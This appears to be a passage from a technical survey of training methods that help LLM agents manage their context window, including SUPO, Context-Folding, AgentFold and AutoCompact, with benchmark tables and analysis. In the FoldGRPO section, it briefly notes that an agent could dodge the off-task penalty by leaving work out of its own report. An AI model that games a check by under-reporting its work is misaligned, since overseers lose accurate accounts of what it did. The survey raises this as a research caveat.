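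Lu and colleagues used three kinds of task. CodeGym turns programming puzzles into long series of function calls, which the agent has to make one at a time without writing any code. They trained on 12,800 of its problems and tested on 128 that came from different puzzles and needed more calls. For BrowseComp-Plus, they trained on 730 of the 830 questions and tested on the other 100. Their conference poster adds SWE-bench Verified. The baseline in each case is GRPO without summaries.

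| | CodeGym | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Seed-OSS-36B | Seed-OSS-36B |
| SUPO's window (tokens) | 4,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Summaries allowed | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| GRPO's window (tokens) | 32,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Solved with summaries, before training (%) | 32.8 | 31.0 | 46.8 |
| Solved after GRPO (%) | 44.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| Solved after SUPO (%) | 47.7 | 53.0 | 55.0 |
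| Tool calls per task, GRPO | 52.1 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Tool calls per task, SUPO | 54.7 | 19.2 | 74.9 |

On CodeGym, both agents can process the same total amount of text. SUPO scored 3.2 points higher, a difference of four problems out of 128, which could be chance. The more interesting result is that SUPO did at least as well with a window of 4,000 tokens as the other agent did with 32,000.

SUPO's leads on the other two benchmarks are larger, but there it could also process three or ten times as much text as the baseline. It used that extra capacity to make almost three times as many tool calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, the GRPO agent made fewer calls as training went on.

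One CodeGym problem illustrates what the model learned. Given the heights of 13 students in a row, the agent had to count the pairs in which the earlier student is shorter than the later one. It could compare only one pair per call. Before training, the model's summary gave the count so far, 28, but not which pairs it had compared. The agent then resumed in the wrong place, skipped many comparisons and answered 43. After training, the summary gave both the count, 41, and the next pair to compare. The agent finished the list and correctly answered 57.

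The trained summary misstated the last pair the agent had compared, but it named the right pair to compare next. Besides writing better notes, the trained model had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning before each call. It therefore fit 52 calls into the first segment instead of 32, and had less work left when it had to summarize.

The answer to one BrowseComp-Plus question was an author of an article that the agent found both before and after training. Only the trained model included the authors' names in its summary. Lu and colleagues chose these examples themselves, so the examples show what training can change in a summary but not how often it does.

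### Unfinished rollouts

SUPO limits the number of summaries and allows at most 100 steps. A rollout that reaches either limit before the agent answers gets no reward, but it may contain good summaries, and penalizing it would teach the model to avoid long rollouts. SUPO therefore masks such rollouts, which means it counts their zero rewards in the group's average but doesn't train the model on their tokens.

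When Lu and colleagues removed the mask, the model learned to finish before it needed a summary. The success rate of rollouts that still included a summary fell to zero during training. The agent trained without the mask scored 44 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 53 per cent with it, and made 10.7 tool calls per question, compared with 19.2. The scores are not strictly comparable, because they stopped the run without the mask after three passes through the data instead of five when it was going badly.

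This collapse does not seem inevitable. ReSum counts unfinished rollouts as failures, and its agents still came to rely more on summaries after training. However, ReSum has no limit on summaries, and its agents do not write the summaries themselves.

Another choice is which average to measure rewards against. Suppose one rollout succeeds after three segments and another fails after one. The mean score over rollouts is 0.5, so the success is 0.5 above it. The mean over segments is 0.75, so the success is only 0.25 above it. Averaging over segments therefore weakens the signal from long successes. SUPO averages over rollouts, and when Lu and colleagues switched to segments, its scores fell to 42.1 per cent on CodeGym and 49 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus.

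They left training with a critic to future work.

### Allowing more summaries than in training

An agent that has learned to continue from two summaries might be able to continue from many more. Lu and colleagues tested this on the 100 held-out BrowseComp-Plus questions by raising the limit on the number of summaries without further training. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Summaries allowed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
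|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28 | 31 | 33 | 37 | 37 |
| After GRPO | 39 | 43 | 44 | 49 | 50 |
| After SUPO | 35 | 53 | 56 | 59 | 60 |

SUPO's score rose by seven points when the limit on summaries increased from two, as in training, to 23, so training on fairly short rollouts can prepare an agent for longer ones. But the GRPO model, which had never trained with summaries, also gained seven points, and the untrained model gained six. More room to search seems to help any of these models. SUPO's training raised scores at every limit from two summaries up, but did not increase the gain from allowing more. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points are uncertain.

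The table also allows a fairer comparison with GRPO. When both models could write two summaries, SUPO led by 10 points instead of 14.

Lu and colleagues also ran the models with a single window of 192,000 tokens and no summaries. The SUPO model scored 52 per cent, almost the same as with two summaries, and the GRPO model scored 46 per cent. More than half of SUPO's advantage remained in this test, where better notes could not help, so SUPO probably also taught the model to search longer and more thoroughly. The summaries still partly explain this, since they made the longer training rollouts possible.

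### How well do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Two other groups have since run SUPO on their own agents. *ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared SUPO with untrained ReSum on two small search agents with inputs of up to 30,000 tokens. It also trained the same agents with reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions without context management. The table shows average scores over four search benchmarks.

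| Method | WebSailor-7B | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No summaries, no further training | 25.5 | 42.9 |
| ReSum, agent not trained | 32.1 | 45.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without summaries | 35.8 | 47.9 |
| SUPO | 36.3 | 49.1 |

SUPO beat untrained ReSum by about four points on both agents, but it beat reinforcement learning without summaries by only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Many of the questions may have been too short to need a summary. Wu and colleagues left one of the four benchmarks, xBench-DeepSearch, out of their own tests for that reason. On BrowseComp, where searches run longer, SUPO's lead over training without summaries was still only about two points.

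Xie and colleagues found a larger difference on BrowseComp-Plus, where a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 36.1 per cent with SUPO and 28.9 per cent with GRPO. This supports SUPO's advantage on long searches, though the lead is about half what Lu and colleagues reported. Xie and colleagues also found that SUPO's rollouts kept growing during training, with more tool calls, longer responses and longer generation times.

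It is also unclear whether the agent has to write its own summaries. Pan and colleagues compared SUPO only with untrained ReSum, so their results do not separate the effect of training the summaries from that of training the agent. *SUMONE* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It trains a small separate summarizer in advance, then uses it while the agent learns search or coding tasks. On the search benchmark DeepSearchQA, the resulting agent scored 0.55, compared with 0.57 for an agent that summarized for itself. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent with the separate summarizer scored 0.68, the best of the methods compared, and the average cost of running it fell by a quarter, from 0.052 to 0.039. On these results, a good specialized summarizer can do about as well as the agent itself.

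However, a summarizer that doesn't suit the task can hurt performance. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) applied ReSum's method to a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, without training. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus barely changed, from 0.379 to 0.385, but its score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE fell from 0.133 to 0.062. ReSum was designed for web search, where a short list of established facts can be enough for an agent to continue. A coding agent also needs to know what it has changed and what it has already tried.

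### The other ReSum

A different method, also called *ReSum* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, June 2026), trains models to pause and summarize while they reason about a mathematics problem, in a single response of at most 4,096 tokens. The summary joins the earlier reasoning without replacing any of it, so this is not compaction in the sense used here: the model can still read everything that came before the summary.

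During training, the method creates alternative versions of an existing response. At some points it inserts a phrase such as "in summary", and where the model had already written such a phrase, it removes it. The model then continues from each edit, and comparing the results shows whether summarizing helped at that point. The model also gets a small bonus of up to 0.2 for summarizing, whether or not its answer is correct.

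Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.6 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, four points higher than with GRPO. Its responses were also about 18.6 per cent shorter than with DGPO, another variant of GRPO, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer repeated attempts and checks. The model saves tokens by writing less rather than by removing text from its context.

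## How does an agent learn to open a subtask and fold it away?

ReSum and SUPO summarize when the window is nearly full, which may happen in the middle of a piece of work. *Folding* lets the agent choose when to condense its context. It opens a temporary branch for a subtask, does the work there, and keeps only a short report when the branch closes. Sun and colleagues, at ByteDance Seed, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, introduced the method as Context-Folding in October 2025, along with a training algorithm called FoldGRPO. The version published at the 2026 ICML conference, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, calls the algorithm FoldPO.

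### One branch from start to finish

Context-Folding gives the agent two extra tools. The *branch* tool takes a short label and detailed instructions for a subtask, and the *return* tool takes a message describing the outcome. They work like this:

1. In the main thread, the agent plans its work and calls *branch*.
2. The agent continues inside the branch, where it sees the main thread so far and the new instructions.
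3. It searches, reads or edits files until the subtask is done, then calls *return*.
4. The harness deletes the contents of the branch and puts the return message in the main thread, directly after the call that opened the branch.
5. The agent carries on in the main thread and can open another branch.

A branch cannot open further branches. In the invented lighthouse example, the agent might use its first branch to find out who designed the lighthouse.

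| Content of the context | Tokens just before folding | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 500 | 500 |
| Plan and call to *branch* | 300 | 300 |
| Search for the lighthouse, with ten results | 7,000 | – |
| Local history page that names Ada Moss | 10,000 | – |
| Return message | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 17,900 | 900 |

A second branch could look for where Moss studied. If the agent wasted time in that branch on the painter of the same name, the detour would disappear with the branch, unless the agent mentioned it in the message.

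Sun and colleagues write the deletion as a function $\mathcal{F}$ applied to the history. If action $a_2$ opens a branch, $a_4$ closes it and $o_4$ is the return message, then

$$\mathcal{F}(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3, o_3, a_4, o_4) = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4)$$

and the model chooses its next action from the shorter version. In one of their real examples, the agent had to identify a research publication from a list of clues. It found a candidate, failed to confirm all the clues, widened the search and found the right paper. The four branches reduced a history of 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

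Folding doesn't undo anything the agent did, so if a coding agent edits a file in a branch, the return message has to mention the edit.

### Rolling back the stored computation

As a model reads, the software running it stores intermediate results for every token in a *KV cache* so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text at the next call. The results for a token depend only on the text up to that point. When a branch closes, the main thread up to the *branch* call has not changed, so its stored results are still valid. The software rolls the cache back to that point, dropping the entries for the branch. In the lighthouse example, it keeps the results for the first 800 tokens and processes only the 100-token message.

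Opening a branch is cheap for the same reason, because the branch starts with text that the model has already read.

### How folding differs from summaries and sub-agents

A summary forced by a full window has to cover the whole history, whatever the agent was doing at the time. Folding replaces one finished subtask with a short message and leaves the rest of the main thread word for word. The agent writes that message when it knows how the subtask turned out, so it should be easier to tell which details matter. However, nothing shortens the main thread, which grows with every plan and message, so an agent that does too much of its work there will still run out of room.

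Folding resembles a system of several agents in which a main agent hands out subtasks. Developers usually design the roles in such systems by hand, whereas a folding agent makes up each subtask as it goes. Its branches also start with the main thread's context, so they need fewer instructions, and they run one at a time. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) takes delegation further by storing a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment, where the model writes code that calls the same model on pieces of the prompt.

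### FoldGRPO and its three penalties

During training, the main thread and each branch become separate sequences, so a rollout with five branches gives six sequences that share one outcome reward. As in SUPO, the algorithm takes the group average over rollouts.

Sun and colleagues found that this reward alone did not teach the agent to fold well. The agent did too much work in the main thread and used up its window. It also failed to return when a subtask was done, and simply started on the next piece of work in the same branch. FoldGRPO therefore adds a penalty $Q_{i,t}$ to the reward of individual tokens:

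$$A_{i,t} = \frac{\max(0,\ R_i + Q_{i,t}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the outcome reward of rollout $i$, either 1 or 0, $t$ is the position of a token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's outcome rewards. In words, the algorithm adds the penalty, which is never positive, to the reward, clips the result so that it cannot fall below 0, and compares it with the group's average as usual. Without penalties, this is ordinary GRPO. There are three penalties:

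- **Too much work in the main thread.** Once the main thread fills more than half the window, all its tokens get −1, except those in turns that open a branch. This pushes long searches and file reading into branches.
- **Leaving the subtask.** A small model, GPT-5-nano, reads the branch's instructions and return message and judges whether the agent did anything outside the subtask. If so, every token in the branch gets −0.2. This teaches the agent to return when the subtask is finished.
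- **Failed tool calls.** Every token in a turn with a failed call gets −1. Such turns waste space wherever they occur, so this penalty is not specific to folding.

The clipping has a less obvious effect. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group succeed, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Token | Reward after penalty and clipping | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| In a successful rollout, no penalty | 1 | +1 |
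| In a successful rollout, branch judged off-task | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| In a successful rollout, penalty of −1 | 0 | −1 |
| In a failed rollout, with or without a penalty | 0 | −1 |

The penalties only matter in rollouts that succeed, since a failed rollout already has the lowest possible reward. A penalty of −1 lowers a token's reward to that of a failed rollout. The off-task penalty is much milder, and training still makes the tokens of an off-task branch more likely unless more than 80 per cent of the group succeeds (at least seven in a group of eight).

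The off-task judge also depends on the agent's own report of its work. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TreeFlex*, a rival method from Meta AI, that a report can leave work out, and their judge checks each search instead. In principle, an agent trained with FoldGRPO could avoid the penalty by reporting less of its work.

The agent gets no separate reward for a good return message and learns what to put in one from the outcome reward. But unlike an ordinary tool call, the message determines what the agent will see later, and *FoldAct* (2025) makes this difference central to its method.

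### Results with the same window

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B for 50 steps on each kind of task. They used 680 BrowseComp-Plus questions for training and the other 150 for testing. For coding, they trained on 740 tasks from other datasets and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent in the table had a window of 32,768 tokens, and the folding agent could open up to ten branches. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

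| Agent | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when the window is full | GRPO | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Summarizes when the window is full | GRPO | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folds | none | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folds | GRPO | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folds | FoldGRPO | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO raised the folding agent's score by 14.7 points on search and 7.2 on coding, and the penalties added another 5.3 on search and 1.6 on coding. The 5.3 comes from the paper's table, but its text reports 7.7. The gains from the penalties amount to eight of 150 search questions and eight of 500 coding problems in a single test run, so they could be due to chance.

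The advantage of folding over summarizing is also modest when both agents train with plain GRPO, at 4 points on search and 1.4 on coding. With the penalties, the lead grows to 9.3 and 3.0 points, but the summarizing agent had no penalties designed to improve its behavior.

Training helped most on medium and hard questions. On the hardest search questions, the agent's total output grew from about 100,000 tokens to more than 160,000 during training. When Sun and colleagues combined 50 easy questions into one task and removed the limit of ten branches, the agent opened an average of 32.6 branches, more than it had ever needed in training.

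### What the penalties changed

The effect on the agent's behaviour is much clearer than the effect on its scores.

| | Untrained | GRPO | FoldGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BrowseComp-Plus** | | | |
| Finished within the limit (%) | 80.6 | 73.8 | 93.5 |
| Length of main thread (tokens) | 12,195 | 22,285 | 7,752 |
| Branches that stayed on task (%) | 77.4 | 76.2 | 89.5 |
| Branches per task | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
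| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
| Finished within the limit (%) | 78.1 | 61.2 | 96.2 |
| Length of main thread (tokens) | 47,475 | 48,908 | 8,885 |
| Branches that stayed on task (%) | 47.3 | 41.9 | 75.4 |
| Branches per task | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Plain GRPO made the agent better at the tasks but worse at managing its context. It finished less often, and on search its main thread nearly doubled in length. FoldGRPO reversed both changes. For coding, two of the main-thread lengths exceed the 32,768-token window, so they were presumably measured under a looser limit.

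Some of this is unsurprising, because FoldGRPO directly penalizes long main threads and off-task branches. The improved behavior also did not raise scores much. On coding, the agent trained with FoldGRPO finished 96.2 per cent of its attempts, compared with 61.2 per cent for GRPO, but the share of problems it solved was only 1.6 points higher. A coding agent can run out of context after fixing the bug, and if the test still counts that fix, finishing the attempt makes little difference to the score.

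### Does folding work with other models?

Li and colleagues ran the folding agent with smaller models, using its developers' open-source reimplementation. On the same 150 search questions, an untrained 4B model scored 33.1 per cent with folding and 36.2 per cent with its full history in a 32,768-token window. An untrained 30B model did better with folding, scoring 46.1 per cent against 42.6. After training, the 4B model scored 42.8 per cent with folding and 41.5 per cent with its full history.

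That small difference combines a loss on easy questions with a gain on hard ones. On questions that an ordinary agent almost always gets right, the trained folding agent scored 85.1 per cent, compared with 90.5 for the full-history agent. On questions that an ordinary agent never got right in eight attempts, it scored 8.4 per cent, compared with 3.9. Splitting up a short search seems to do some harm, and folding helps only when the search is long.

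On coding, Li and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, given the released prompt, opened a branch in only two of 1,500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it, so there was almost no folding to reward. They also had to remove two of the penalties, because when a successful rollout contains no branches, the released code penalizes every turn and by default sets the reward to zero. That would have removed nearly all the successes from training. The score still rose from 31.7 to 43.3 per cent, but mainly because the agent learned to finish before its context was full.

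Li and colleagues then wrote a new prompt that asks for a series of small branches, each returning one checkable result, such as a single edit or test run. The new prompt alone raised the untrained model's score from 31.7 to 49.5 per cent, more than training had achieved with the old prompt. Training with the new prompt lowered the score to 45.2 per cent.

The likely cause is a mismatch between training and testing. In training, a fix counted only if the agent declared the task finished, while the test graded the code in whatever state the agent left it. The share of attempts that were both finished and solved rose from 31.5 to 40.8 per cent, but the share solved without a proper finish fell from 18.1 to 4.4 per cent, which more than cancelled the gain.

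TreeFlex keeps what folding deletes. It saves the state at the end of each stretch of work, including the files in coding tasks, so the agent can return to any saved state and try something else. After training, it scored 48.8 per cent on search with the 4B model and 54.9 per cent on coding with the 9B model, well ahead of the folding agent on both. But its coding runs took 29 minutes on average, compared with six for the folding agent, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from being able to go back.

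It is also uncertain whether an agent needs penalties to learn to fold. *Octopus* (Sha, Li and Zhao, 2026) trained a 4B model to open branches that run at the same time. Before training, the branching tools made almost no difference on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with 26.3 per cent against 26.0 for a single agent, because the model rarely used them. After training, it scored 42.6 per cent with an outcome reward alone and 39.5 per cent with penalties added. These were not FoldGRPO's penalties, and the agent trained with them explored less text, about 98,000 tokens per question instead of 144,000. Still, the result shows that an outcome reward can be enough.

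### Running branches in parallel

Context-Folding runs one branch at a time, but independent subtasks could run side by side. Sun and colleagues trained a version that could do this on BrowseComp-Plus. It ran about 2.3 branches in parallel on average and read 110 web pages per question, compared with 80 for the sequential version. It scored 61.3 per cent and the sequential version scored 62.0, a difference of one question.

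Sun and colleagues suggest that these questions are *depth-first*, meaning that each search depends on what the last one found. An agent can't look up where a lighthouse's designer studied until it knows who designed it. Parallel branches should help more with broad tasks, such as filling in a table about 50 companies. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on such tasks, with a lead agent and sub-agents that search in parallel, each in its own context.

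*Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit on depth-first questions. Qwen3.5-4B, trained to hand subtasks to sub-agents, scored 31.4 or 32.5 per cent on BrowseComp, depending on the training method. The same model trained as a single agent scored 32.0 per cent. With compaction instead of sub-agents, it scored 35.3 and 38.9 per cent under the two methods.

Octopus did much better with parallel branches, but it also differs from Context-Folding in other ways. Its branches can read one another's stored computation directly, so they are not limited to short messages, and they can open branches of their own. When Sha and colleagues allowed this nesting, the score rose from 42.6 to 49.6 per cent, although the two models had trained for different numbers of steps. A single agent with a 143,000-token window scored 32.1 per cent after training. Sha and colleagues did not compare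 Octopus with the same system running its branches one after another, so it is unclear how much the parallelism contributed to accuracy. It did save time, because the agent generated about 19,000 tokens per question but the longest sequence it had to generate in order was about 9,900 tokens.

### AgentFold: folding past turns into notes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentFold*, use the word "fold" for something different. Their web agent does not open branches. It keeps a list of notes on earlier steps, plus the full text of its latest action and result. At every turn it writes a folding instruction along with its next action, and the instruction can do one of two things:

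- It can turn the latest step into a new note and leave the older notes alone.
- It can merge the latest step with several earlier notes into a single one.

In one example, the agent spent steps 6 to 16 on a line of search that led nowhere. At step 17 it replaced those steps with one note recording the dead end, then tried a different approach. AgentFold can decide that a series of steps was a subtask after taking them, whereas a folding agent as Sun and colleagues define it has to decide before starting.

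Keeping separate notes should avoid the losses that build up when an agent rewrites a single memory many times, as MemAgent does, because a note loses nothing while it is left unchanged. The agent can still omit a fact when it first writes a note or merges several.

AgentFold learned all of this from examples rather than by reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues had open models generate examples of agents working in this format, discarded steps with formatting mistakes and runs with too many tool errors, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to imitate the rest. They name reinforcement learning as the next step. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *AgentFold* no longer describes the training, but it gives the same scores, so the training probably did not change.

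The agent's context grew from about 3,500 tokens to only 7,000 over 100 turns, and the agent answered 36.2 per cent of BrowseComp questions correctly. Its accuracy kept rising as Ye and colleagues raised the turn limit to 256, while GLM-4.5, a much larger model that kept its full history, stopped improving after 64 turns. Other research groups built the comparison agents and trained them on different examples, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the notes.

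*HIPIF* (2026) combines elements of both designs and trains its agent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent divides a task into subgoals and keeps the full history of the current subgoal and a short record of earlier progress.

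## Can a model learn when to compress and what to keep word for word?

ReSum and SUPO summarize when the context reaches a certain length, whatever the agent is doing. This can happen just after a coding agent receives a long error message, before it has worked out the cause. The summary may describe the error only roughly and omit the exact file path and line number the agent needs. Several groups have therefore trained models to decide when to compress and which text to keep word for word.

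When to compress and what to keep word for word can both matter a good deal even without training. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Each model solved 6.7 to 8.7 percentage points more of the problems when the harness summarized only the older history and left recent turns unchanged than when it summarized everything. On 25 of the problems, they also varied the number of tokens that triggered a summary. Raising it from 10,000 to 20,000 increased the share that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved with plain summaries from 50.7 to 62.7 per cent. The higher trigger also meant fewer summaries, so the gain may have little to do with when they happened. Another model, Devstral, solved 72 to 73 per cent at every trigger in a similar test.

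### AutoCompact: compacting by choice

*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a *compact* action that it can use at any time. The agent writes a summary of its findings, the state of the code and the remaining work. The harness then replaces the earlier history with this summary but keeps the original task unchanged. A good time to compact might be after the agent has found the cause of a bug and before it starts on the fix.

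The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, rarely used the action, even when its prompt contained rules for doing so. As with folding, reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behaviour that almost never occurs. Training therefore starts with corrected examples:

1. The base model works on a coding task and proposes one action at a time.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, judges each proposal, seeing only the history up to that point.
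3. If the proposal is poor, the judge writes a better one, and the harness carries that out instead.
4. The base model continues from the corrected history.

The judge checks for three kinds of mistake: compacting too early or too late, leaving something important out of a summary, and ignoring the summary afterwards, for example by repeating a search whose result is already in it. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,052 corrected runs on 379 tasks and trained the model to imitate them. About half of the runs are examples of writing summaries, and the rest are split almost evenly between when to compact and what to do next.

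The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using eight attempts at each task and an outcome reward for passing the tests. As in SUPO, the summary gets the same advantage as the rest of the rollout, and so does the decision to compact. There is no bonus for compacting and no separate penalty for a bad summary.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. SWE-PolyBench Verified is a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages.

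| Agent | Compacts | Limit (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | never | 256,000 | 30.4 | 19.5 |
| Untrained | at a fixed length | 16,000 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| CompactionRL | at a fixed length | 16,000 | 32.7 | 19.8 |
| AutoCompact, imitation only | when it chooses | 256,000 | 32.2 | 21.7 |
| AutoCompact, after reinforcement learning | when it chooses | 256,000 | 39.6 | 24.5 |

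AutoCompact beat CompactionRL by 6.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, but its context window was also 16 times as large. The agents with a fixed trigger had to compact at 16,000 tokens, while AutoCompact never reached its limit, so the gain could come from better timing, the larger window, or both. Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoCompact with a forced trigger at 16,000 tokens. It beat the untrained model at every budget they tried, but the untrained model had also received none of the coding training.

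That practice probably explains most of the gain. Reinforcement learning added 7.4 points, compared with 1.8 from imitation, and the same rewards might well have improved an agent that never compacts. Zhang and colleagues did not train such an agent, but they ran the trained AutoCompact agent with its *compact* calls switched off, so it kept its full history. With a budget of $4 per task, its solve rate fell by only 1.9 points, a small part of its 9.2-point lead over the untrained model.

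With a budget of $0.10, switching off compaction lowered the agent's score by 19.9 points. A run ends when the budget is spent, and a shorter context makes each call cheaper, so an agent that compacts can do more work.

### Did the agent learn to compact at sensible points?

AutoCompact provides indirect evidence. The agent compacted on 44.3 per cent of tasks after imitation and 58.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Between those two stages, the share of summaries that left out important facts about the task or the code fell from 3.1 to 0.2 per cent, and the share without a concrete next step fell from 8.2 to 2.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues measured these omissions with a keyword search and some manual checks.

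These numbers cover how often the agent compacts and what it writes, but not whether it compacts at good moments. Researchers could test this directly by having the judge grade the trained agent's timing, or by moving its compactions to random points and counting how many problems it still solves.

A keyword search can also miss a bad summary. On one problem from the Django project, the agent trained only by imitation recorded an unresolved syntax error in its summary but listed finishing the task as the next step. The code failed with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning, the agent wrote in its summary for the same problem that the edits were complete and that it would run a check before submitting, and the code passed.

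*Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the timing itself. Its agent has a single editing tool, which it uses to delete earlier steps by number and replace them with a note it writes. All other steps stay word for word. The agent can later delete its notes in the same way.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They again started with imitation because even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored the tool, called it repeatedly or lost track of the task after an edit. In reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.1 for a run that exceeds 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 for anything else.

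The main test combines two to eight questions in one task, as MEM1's did. The 14B agent answered 59.1 per cent of the questions correctly and used fewer than half as many tokens as an agent with the same training but no editing tool, which answered 51.4 per cent correctly. On single questions, the two agents were almost equal, at 53.7 and 53.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then forced the agent to edit its context every five turns. Its average score fell from 59.1 to 58.2 per cent, and it used fewer tokens. The fixed schedule did slightly better on tasks with two questions (67.2 per cent against 66.0) and worse on tasks with eight (51.6 against 54.3). These differences are small given 200 tasks at each level, but they suggest that choosing when to edit matters little until the task is long.

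The agent's choices look sensible. The 14B model usually deleted either about two steps or about six at a time. Zhang and colleagues interpret the small deletions as tidying up during research, and the large ones as clearing away the work on a finished question. The 7B model deleted about six steps each time.

### Keeping the exact text within reach

The Memory as Action agent cannot recover a deleted step. *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent two tools for saving and consulting the original text. One summarizes everything since the last summary and saves the original messages to disk. The other lets the agent ask a question about a saved stretch of messages, and a language model reads the originals and returns the relevant parts. The agent decides when to compress, but a separate model call writes the summary.

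Li and colleagues call this lossless, which is true of the files on disk. The agent still has to detect that something is missing and request it, and the model that answers can leave things out.

ACM trains Qwen3.5-9B using a much larger model from the same family instead of a task reward. The smaller model attempts the tasks, and the larger one reviews its runs. The larger model adds compression where the smaller one is repeating itself without making progress, and replaces premature compression with another search or a final answer. The smaller model continues from the correction, and training then moves its prediction for each token closer to the larger model's.

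On 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.0 per cent with its full history, 63.5 per cent with the two tools and no training, and 72.7 per cent after training. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding scores were 48.9, 50.8 and 53.0 per cent. A more capable model does not necessarily use such tools on its own. GPT-5.5, for example, almost never called either.

Li and colleagues also conclude that weak models get no measurable benefit from training in context management. Qwen3-4B-Thinking ended every BrowseComp-Plus run after two turns and got 3.4 per cent of the questions right, while Qwen3.5-9B averaged 19.4 turns and got 57.3 per cent. In one run, the 4B model had used 23,000 of its 131,000 tokens when it wrote that it could search more, then wrote that it couldn't do real searches, and guessed. Such short runs never fill the context, so better compression cannot change the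 result and training cannot reward it.

This conclusion comes from the model's runs, as Li and colleagues did not try to train it. The problem also seems to be that this model gives up early, rather than that it is small. Octopus trained another 4B model to use branches on the same benchmark, with a large gain.

*Memex(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose which passages to save word for word. The agent quotes a few words from the start, middle and end of a passage, and the harness finds the passage and stores it under a label. This way, the agent doesn't have to copy out a long error message and can't introduce mistakes by doing so. The agent's summary lists each label with a short description, and the agent can load any passage again later.

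In one example, the agent is fixing a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. It replaces about 5,400 tokens of history with a summary of about 300. The summary contains the plan for the fix and six labels, one of which points to lines 140 to 206 of the faulty file.

Agents sometimes need the original text after compacting it. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that agents later went back to the archived text for at least 3.5 to 18.6 per cent of their compactions, depending on the model.

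### Using ordinary files as memory

A coding agent can keep exact text by writing it to files. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on shopping, coding, research and machine-learning tasks, with rewards only for the tasks themselves. The agent must update a short file before the harness clears its context, and it can create other files at any time. It solved 54.4 per cent of the test tasks on average, compared with 48.0 per cent for CompactionRL trained on the same tasks. When trained with only the required file, it solved 41.8 per cent, so the optional files seem to matter. A third agent, with six special memory tools, solved 25.3 per cent and used those tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Luo and colleagues suggest that the base model learned file commands from its original training on code, while the special tools are unfamiliar.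 Erasing the trained agent's memory files the first time its context was cleared lowered the average by 14.1 points, which shows that it depends on what it saves.

### What does the extra freedom cost?

Every new tool adds decisions that the agent must learn from the same final score. ContextPilot gives its agent 17 tools. Besides deleting, summarizing or compressing single messages, the agent can make plans, keep notes, record events and the links between them, and fold its whole history into a summary that it can search later. The agent earns reward for a correct answer and a valid format, minus a penalty for invalid tool calls or an overlong context.

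Pan and colleagues tested these tools on four sets of questions about long texts. With the tools but no training in using them, Qwen3.5-397B's average score rose from 80.6 to 87.2 per cent, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 45.9 to 27.6 per cent. Both models also had a smaller context window when they used the tools, but only the larger one could compensate. After training to imitate examples from Qwen3.5-397B, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8 per cent.

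Ordinary GRPO then added only 1.1 points. To improve on this, Pan and colleagues ran the task several more times from the edits that seemed to matter most, namely those that greatly changed the length of the context or made the model's next words less certain. The work before each branching point got the average reward of all the runs that continued from it. If three of four runs succeeded, for example, that work got 0.75, where a single run would have given it 0 or 1. This raised the gain from reinforcement learning to 3.6 points, for a final score of 69.4 per cent.

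The method needs a lot of extra sampling, since at least half of the 128 stretches collected for each question come from these additional runs. On web search, where Pan and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, ContextPilot also beat SUPO, but only by 2.0 points with WebSailor-7B and 1.0 with WebExplorer-8B.

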